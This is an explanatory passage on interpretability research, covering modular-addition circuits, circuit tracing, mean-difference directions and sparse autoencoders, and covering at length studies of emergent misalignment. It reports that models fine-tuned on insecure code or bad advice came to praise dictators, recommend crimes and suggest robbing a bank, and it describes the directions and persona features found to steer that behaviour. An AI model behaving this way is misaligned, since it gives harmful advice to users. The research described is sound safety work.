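In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the method of multiplying sines and cosines the "clock" and found that some networks solve modular addition with a different method, the "pizza". *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) remarks that the clock method resembles how people read a clock, and that the pizza method was unfamiliar but could still be understood.

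The pizza algorithm also puts numbers on a circle, but it averages their positions instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 0 and 4. The point halfway between 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All these midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can identify the sum from the line. This doesn't work for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where the lines for all the sums meet.

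For one frequency, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle for one frequency are usually not nearly opposite on the circle for another.

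Both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy, so a test score doesn't show which method a network uses. Their outputs still differ, because the difference between the two input numbers affects how strongly each frequency contributes to the output in the pizza method but not in the clock method. Zhong and colleagues found that the method a network learned depended on design settings, such as its width and how much its attention could vary with the input.

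*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm covers the solutions that earlier work treated as different. This is plausible at a coarse enough level, since the clock and pizza methods both put numbers on several circles and combine the results. They count as variants of one mechanism if the question is how the network combines the circles, but as two mechanisms if the question is how it adds within each circle.

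### Neurons whose errors cancel

An average can also be part of a mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that added numbers modulo 23. After training, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights followed cosine curves of the same frequency. The incoming curve was shifted by an angle φ, called its phase, and the outgoing curve by 2φ.

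A single neuron of this kind is not very useful. If it squares its input instead of applying ReLU, which makes the mathematics easier, its contribution to the score of an answer z for the inputs x and y is proportional to

cos(w(x + y − z)) + 2cos(wz + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + z) + 4φ)

Only the first term favours the right answer, and the other two are noise that varies with the neuron's phase. If four neurons have phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the noise terms add up to zero and the useful term is four times as large. He et al. compare this to a majority vote. In their trained network, the phases within a frequency group were spread almost evenly, and the averages of their sines and cosines were close to zero.

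These averages help explain how the network adds, because the output layer sums the neurons' contributions and so depends on the noise in them cancelling out. Removing the neurons with phases of 0° and 90° from the example would leave some of the noise uncancelled. Organisation also matters, as it did in the exclusive-or network. If the neurons exchanged outgoing weights, the doubled phases would no longer match and the useful term would largely disappear.

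The same paper explains how each neuron ends up with one frequency. All the frequencies are weakly present in its random starting weights, and they compete during training. The winner tends to be the one that starts out strongest and with its phases best aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why training finds such frequencies at all, since their usefulness doesn't guarantee that it will. Its proposed explanation is based on statistics of the training data, which determine the largest terms in the early weight updates. If this is right, those statistics explain how the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues described originates.

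### The case against mechanisms in large models

It took a great deal of manual work to explain this one small network, and language models are many thousands of times larger. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanisms are the wrong level at which to study them. Their argument has roughly this form:

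1. Large AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Scientists understand complex systems through their large-scale properties, not by tracing their smallest parts.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what such a model does, including the unusual cases where the risks often lie.
4. More than a decade of research into mechanisms has produced almost no lasting results.
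5. So researchers should work less on mechanisms and more on large-scale patterns of activity.

Few people dispute that large models are complex systems, but the comparison with other sciences is less convincing as an argument against mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't trace molecules. Meteorologists do, however, explain rain by a mechanism with large parts, in which a mass of cold air pushes under warm air and lifts it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues likewise reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and no level is the only real one. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that models often keep working when researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that organisation matters more than single components. Mechanists can agree, since they count organisation as part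 of a mechanism.

The argument about length is stronger. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture everything the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. The modular-addition network fits this reasoning well, since its algorithm takes a few lines and a pocket calculator can do the task. But researchers usually want to explain one behaviour at a time. "The model looks up which state the city is in and then names that state's capital" is a short explanation, even if the facts about cities and capitals take up a lot of space in the weights.

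The point about unusual cases also applies to the large-scale patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. These patterns leave out more detail than circuits do, so they should miss more exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that they aim to control models rather than explain them completely, and that researchers can test control directly. That is a good reason to use large-scale patterns as tools, but it doesn't show that they explain more than circuits. Sometimes knowing the mechanism even lets researchers predict the difficult cases, as with the pizza algorithm and numbers that are nearly opposite.

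Their evidence about the field's record is mixed. They cite saliency maps, which supposedly highlight the parts of an image that a decision depends on. Some of these maps clearly failed the control test, because they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but to quite different ones when researchers used another dataset. Researchers spent months finding the components that performed one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers said that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's activity into a small number of meaningful units, after these did worse than a simple baseline in a test of detecting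 harmful intent.

Some of this evidence isn't about mechanisms. A saliency map doesn't identify internal parts, and Barez and colleagues classify such maps separately from mechanistic methods. The Chinchilla and autoencoder results are more relevant because they concern large language models and the field's main tools. They justify doubts about how complete and useful the explanations are, but they don't show that the models lack mechanisms people could understand.

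### Tracing circuits in a production model

Two months before that essay, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), one of the most extensive attempts to find mechanisms in a commercial model. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, which replaces the model's blocks of neurons with an imitation made of 30 million units, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. A graph then shows, for one prompt at a time, which units strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers checked important steps by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

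In one example, a model added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the size of the sum, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Neither the correct answer nor this description would have revealed the two paths.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even these explanations cover only part of what happened inside the model. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues note in a companion paper that a graph often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections even after the less important ones are removed, so people have to simplify it further by hand. Success on a quarter of prompts is much better than the essay's verdict of almost no returns would suggest, but it is still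 far from a general understanding of the model, particularly since each graph explains a single prompt and the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Different mechanistic explanations of the same network can pass the same tests equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed.

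They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that matched its activity. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network by interchanging activity between inputs, as in causal abstraction. They tried two algorithms:

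- The output is 1 if at least one input is 1 and the inputs are not both 1.
- The output is 1 if only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

The two algorithms are equivalent as definitions but use different intermediate steps. The researchers found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

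One could reply that exclusive-or is an unusually easy target because many different explanations can fit its four basic input combinations. The rotation account of modular addition has to fit 12,769 input pairs and makes specific predictions about individual neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Stricter criteria might also help. They suggest requiring researchers to account for the parts they leave out as well, because several parts may be able to do the same job, and a circuit that works alone isn't necessarily the one the network relies on.

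### One explanation or many

Whether rival explanations are a problem depends partly on what one expects from an explanation. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up in different ways for different purposes. They criticise the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. For instance, the number of units that a sparse autoencoder produces depends on the researchers' settings. This would look like a failure if there were one correct list of units, but a pluralist can use a fine division for one purpose and a coarse one for another. On their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

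Pluralism fits the accounts of grokking well, because the rotation circuit and the weight norm are answers to different questions. It helps less with the 85 circuits, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level and by the same criteria. If a neuron computes OR in one explanation and AND in another, the two can't both be right about that neuron, even if both are useful for predicting what the network will do.

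Interpretability researchers now disagree about the same choice. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, including an ambitious one, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and a pragmatic one, which works towards safety through proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real problem. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one. Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A pragmatic researcher can use any of the 85 circuits that predicts and controls the network well enough, or an average that does the same, while an ambitious researcher still has to find out which circuit the network uses.

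## Averages over a model's internal activity

To predict or control a language model without first working out its circuits, researchers often average its internal activity. They record one layer's activations on two kinds of text, such as rude and polite replies, average each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a mean-difference direction.

Suppose the layer has two neurons. Their activations are (4, 5) and (4, 7) on two rude replies, and (0, 3) and (2, 1) on two polite ones. The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), so the direction is

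v = (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4)

Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum u · x measures how far an activation x lies along u. It is 7.2 for the average rude reply and 2.2 for the average polite one. A mean-difference direction, like the class means of an image classifier, averages over inputs but keeps a separate value for each neuron.

The direction contains every average difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to rudeness. If the rude replies were also shorter, the direction would partly measure length. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use such a direction to study harmful responses and warn that it may also encode their content or style.

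Two interventions test whether the direction matters. The first, called steering, adds a multiple of it to the model's activity:

x → x + αu

With α = 5, this moves the average polite activity (1, 2) to (4, 6), the average rude activity. If the model then becomes rude, the shift is enough to cause rudeness. The second intervention is an ablation, which removes whatever part of the activity lies along the direction:

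x → x − (u · x)u

The rude activation (4, 7) lies 8 units along u, and removing them leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which lies 0 units along u. If a rude model then becomes polite, its rudeness depended on the direction. But the average polite reply lay 2.2 units along u, so ablation goes past the polite state and may damage something that polite replies need. A large enough disturbance in any direction can also change a model's behaviour, so researchers repeat both interventions with random directions.

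### More features than neurons

A network may not have a single neuron for rudeness, because a layer can represent more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that it works if only a few features are present at a time.

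For example, two neurons can represent three features by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the weighted sum for its direction is 1 and the sums for the other two are −0.5. Setting the negative sums to zero then leaves only the first feature. If all three are present, they add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were. The first neuron's activation changes with every feature, so it doesn't reliably identify any of them, while a weighted sum over both neurons does.

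This is one reason to doubt explanations that rely on selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses work on single neurons as a case study of how interpretability research relied too much on intuition and too little on claims that experiments could refute.

Researchers can compute a mean-difference direction only if they already know which two kinds of text to compare. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without such labels. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

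x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each z measures how active that direction is. For any given input, nearly all the z's are zero. Heap and colleagues mostly used 64 times as many directions as the activity had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Researchers usually call these directions features too, in the hope that each corresponds to one property of the text. According to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

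### Bad behaviour that spreads

Researchers have used both methods to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models, which means training finished models further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not responsible.

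"Emergent" here means that the behaviour spread unexpectedly. It doesn't imply that the behaviour meets any stricter definition of emergence, such as being derivable only by simulation.

Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Usually, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, although Haseeb and Tahir require at least 70 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates depend on the questions, the grader and the thresholds. Percentages are therefore directly comparable only between conditions within the same study.

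Training data other than insecure code can have the same effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All the datasets caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

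Reinforcement learning could also produce the effect, even though it gave the model only a score for each answer and no written examples to imitate. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training drew on something the model already represented.

### A direction for misalignment

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a representation of misalignment by taking a misaligned model's average internal activity on bad answers and subtracting its average on good answers. Wang and colleagues report that adding the resulting direction to a normal model's activity made the model misaligned, while removing it from many differently trained models made them behave better.

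Models trained on different datasets also had similar directions. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarities Soligo and colleagues found were mostly above 0.8.

This method requires researchers to sort a model's answers into good and bad ones before they can compute the direction, so the statistic partly depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Anthropic's persona vectors avoid this problem. Li and colleagues explain that the vectors come from the difference between a model's activity when it is told to be evil and its activity when it is told to be kind. Researchers can compute this difference before they train a misaligned model, which makes it a better candidate by the independence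 test. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain description of a trait is enough to extract its vector automatically, and subtracting a multiple of the vector suppresses the trait.

Wang and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning the model on bad data, and selected the 1,000 features whose averages had increased most as candidates. To test these candidates, they steered the model with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

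The most effective feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a character who ignores the model's rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less misaligned. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment, because its average activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers. The increase in its activation distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The ten features were the best of 1,000, so a repetition would probably find somewhat smaller effects because of regression to the mean. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.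 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and steering misaligned models the other way reduced their rates of misaligned answers almost to the original levels.

No single feature accounts for every kind of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it give more false answers, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase false answers. A feature that explains the overall rate of misalignment well could therefore still explain a particular answer poorly.

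### Removing the direction during training

The strongest evidence that misalignment depends on such directions comes from an experiment by Nadaf, who extracted them from an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in its activity on the response must therefore come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged these differences over the response and combined many such pairs to get a small set of directions, called a subspace. The subspaces for code, medicine, finance and sport overlapped heavily.

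Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while ablating the subspace at every step. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions, compared with 27.7% without the ablation and 27.5% when a random subspace with the same number of directions was ablated instead. Adding the original subspace to the untouched model at five increasing strengths produced misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while adding a random direction of the same length produced none.

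These are large effects in both directions, but the ablation was not very selective. It also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model may have lost the ability to represent any bad character, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because a few random directions out of 5,120 usually contain very little of a model's activity, and the persona subspace may have contained much more. A better comparison would remove equally active directions unrelated to the speaker's character. The result comes from one model and one independent researcher.

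When Nadaf ablated the subspace only after fine-tuning, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared (margin of error 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore seems to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for producing it later. The rest of the misalignment may follow other routes through the model, or the later ablation may be less effective.

The method used to reduce activity along a direction can change the result. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning instead of ablating the direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. For example, if steering subtracts 5 units at every step, training might learn to add 5 units back, and those units would remain when the steering stops. Ablation prevents this because it sets activity along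 the direction to zero, whatever training adds.

The intervention test is whether different ways of changing an average have the same effect, and here they don't. Saying that lower activity along the direction causes better behaviour is therefore misleading unless one also specifies when and how the activity is lowered.

### Where the shared direction fails

Li and colleagues doubt that there is one direction for all emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned separate copies of Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The average similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions, which means those two were almost at right angles.

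When the researchers then ablated the medical model's own direction, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the direction computed from the insecure-code model more than tripled the original rate, to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that removing this second direction would make any model safer would therefore have made the medical model more misaligned.

The format of the data seems to explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as computer code for another model, Qwen, the similarity between the directions from the original and rewritten data was only 0.46. Changing only the format also roughly halved misalignment on average. The medical, financial and sports datasets in much of the earlier research all consist of advice, which may have made the shared direction look more general than it is.

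This is hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that code shares a persona subspace with the other subjects, but the two studies measured different things. Nadaf compared how one untouched model represents reckless and cautious speakers, while Li and colleagues compared the answers of models after fine-tuning. A model might represent reckless speakers in much the same way across subjects, and fine-tuning might change other things that contribute to the mean difference. Nobody has tested this explanation by ablating both kinds of direction from the same set of models.

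### Why narrow training has a broad effect

Even a direction that controlled misalignment perfectly would not explain why training on bad medical advice moves the model along it. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns in its original training to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious and sarcastic ones. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes some of these characters more active, because that raises the probability of the bad answers in the data and so lowers the loss. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts to behave badly outside medicine too.

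A calculation shows how something all the examples share could dominate training. Suppose each of 6,000 examples pushes the model 1 unit in a direction of its own and 0.1 units in a common direction. If the individual directions are all at right angles to each other, the pushes along them combine to a length of √6000, or about 77 units. The pushes in the common direction add up to 600 units. The calculation doesn't explain why the common direction should represent a malicious character rather than, say, somebody who knows little about medicine.

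Three pieces of evidence support the explanation. The misaligned reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce a misaligned model's rate of bad answers to 0.1%, which is easier to understand if fine-tuning had mainly changed how active an existing character was. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from a training collection for text connected with the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. But somebody would have to train a model without such stories to establish that they are responsible.

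Evidence from the start of fine-tuning is weaker. Nadaf calculated the first training step for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pushed the model further towards misaligned answers on 69% of 75 groups of questions, as the persona explanation predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both versions, and ordinary harmless chat pushed the model more strongly the same way than insecure code did. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the teaching version. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in models trained on insecure code.

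Li and colleagues propose that harmful behaviour spreads through ordinary generalisation, in which a model treats new questions like the training examples they resemble. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its internal activity, then measured how far its activity on 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average tended to receive more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less harmful answers. In the original models, it was only −0.07.

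This average does well on the independence test, since researchers can compute it before the misaligned model exists. Changing the format of the data, an intervention that moves the centre, also changed the rate of misalignment. But the correlation probably overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the scatter, and reported the layer where the method worked best. For every dataset except insecure code, three of the four, prompts near the centre were also more open-ended, which might itself have allowed more harmful answers.

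The distance to the centre failed to predict changes in harmfulness when the researchers reworded prompts or added a few random word fragments to them. In the six cases they report, the correlation was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted specifically to predict harmful answers did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. So the model's activity contains information that can predict some effects of small changes in wording, but the distance to the centre is too coarse to capture them.

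*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated questions. This helps explain why fine-tuning on one subject affects answers about others, but not why the original model represents those subjects in a way that makes their activity shift together.

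To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been instructed to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. They concluded that emergent misalignment isn't a complete switch to an evil persona. However, the −0.08 average includes correlations of −0.66 in Olmo and 0.69 in another model. In Olmo, fine-tuning and instruction produced almost the same pattern. The comparison is good evidence against a complete switch in some of the four models, but not in all of them.

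The two explanations are also compatible. Fine-tuning might strengthen a malicious character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

### Meaningful patterns in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situation, because the researchers had tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance. Similarly, someone who tests 1,000 irrelevant directions in a model's internal activity at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 to look significant.

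*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, after its weights were replaced with random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in the model's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. These correlations disappear after correcting for the number of tests. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to deal with.

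A random network can produce a mean-difference direction because it preserves differences between its inputs. Suppose input a is 1 if a review contains "awful", input b is 1 if it contains "lovely", and two neurons have random weights:

neuron 1 = 0.3a − 1.2b

neuron 2 = 0.8a + 0.5b

An "awful" review then gives (0.3, 0.8) and a "lovely" one gives (−1.2, 0.5). The difference, (1.5, 0.3), separates the two kinds of review perfectly, although the network has learned nothing about reviews. Activity depends on both the input and the weights, so a pattern in the activity may come entirely from the data. Similarly, when researchers inferred the BERT neuron's meaning from the sentences that activated it most, its apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

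Heap and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders have this problem. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For a sample of features, another language model explained what each one responded to, then used that explanation to judge whether the words marked in new examples were ones the feature responded to.

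In many cases, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word produced new random input. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, so the score fails the control test.

Features from random networks tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. The average score did not reflect this difference because a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as comparing them with features from random networks.

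An earlier study of chess used autoencoders and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. One possible reason is that a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a single symbol in the record of a game, so a random network can't get it directly from the input the way it can get the word "Tuesday" from text.

### Replies to the random-network objection

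One reply is that a random network is the wrong comparison for interventions. A pattern in a random network's activity can predict whether a review is positive, but the network has no sensible behaviour for steering to change. The evidence on misalignment is mostly changes in behaviour, and in Nadaf's experiment random directions had almost no effect. This is a good defence of directions that pass the intervention test, but not of features that researchers accept only because they are easy to describe.

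Another reply is that finding the data in a network's activity isn't always a mistake. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network still computes something, such as a version of its input that preserves the input's structure, and that an autoencoder may describe this correctly. Some questions are also partly about the data. The distance measure that Li and colleagues use is valuable because it captures how the fine-tuning data relate to other prompts. It is part of an etiological explanation of where misalignment will appear, not a description of how the finished model writes a harmful answer.

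A more pragmatic reply is that a direction only needs to be useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer such large-scale representations to circuits partly for this reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also values usefulness but objects that a test of it can falsely succeed if it has neither a control nor an estimate of uncertainty. It suggests several controls that are easy to run, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the activity at random or using a partly trained network. Each tests a different possibility. Shuffling the labels, for instance, shows what the method finds when the text has no connection to the supposed meaning.

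The number of random directions used for comparison limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if a real direction does better than all B random ones, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(B + 1). With 20 random directions, that is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

### From a direction to attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir used a mean-difference direction to search for the parts of a model responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they calculated the direction by averaging the difference in activity between the good and bad responses in 50 pairs.

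They then took 368 attention heads one at a time and put each head's output from the misaligned model into the original one. They ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activity towards the direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Finally, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model, and did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

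| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The top five heads also did better than every random set in all three models, but with only ten random sets, the p-value for any one model cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 9%. The test used just nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

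The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the direction but tested them by their effect on answers, so the experiment could easily have failed. Its success suggests that the average captured something relevant to the behaviour, even if it also contained differences in style. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between models. When the researchers copied these heads' output from one misaligned model into another, it had 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for bad responses.

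The medical model improved least, even though it had generated all the responses that the researchers used to compute the directions. In every model, some misalignment remained after the replacement, so other components must contribute. The experiment does not show what the five heads respond to in a conversation, or how later layers turn their output into harmful advice.

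## Averages over tests, training runs and model sizes

The misalignment rates in that experiment are averages over a model's answers, not its components. The same is true of most figures people quote about AI systems, including GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which rose from 1% to 8% to 80% as the model grew. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described that jump and a similar one in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, which is little better than guessing. The largest version, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60%.

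The average loss over all text improves smoothly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Suppose sums make up one hundred-thousandth of the text. If a slightly larger model mastered them, cutting its loss on sums from 3 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.00003. A smooth average can therefore hide a jump on one task. But a jump in test scores might also come from the way evaluators score the answers.

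### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a correct answer needs L tokens, then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

The table shows the result for answers of ten tokens.

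| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The same calculation changes the apparent trend in three-digit addition. If each answer had three digits and mistakes in them were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that each digit was right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Between 6 and 13 billion parameters, each doubling of the model's size then adds about 6 points to the share of correct sums and 19 points to the share of correct digits. Between 13 and 175 billion, each doubling adds about 19 points for sums and 13 for digits. Progress on the same answers therefore speeds up when measured by correct sums and slows down when measured by correct digits.

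Mistakes aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. So they tested the argument on models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Performance seemed to jump for answers of four or five digits when they counted only perfect answers, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them.

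Small tests can also hide early progress. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test items and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

They then examined claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. This percentage would be more informative if we also knew how often evaluators use those two metrics. The researchers also deliberately produced new "emergent abilities". Some of their image classifiers improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when a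 set of images counted as correct only if the classifier got all of them right.

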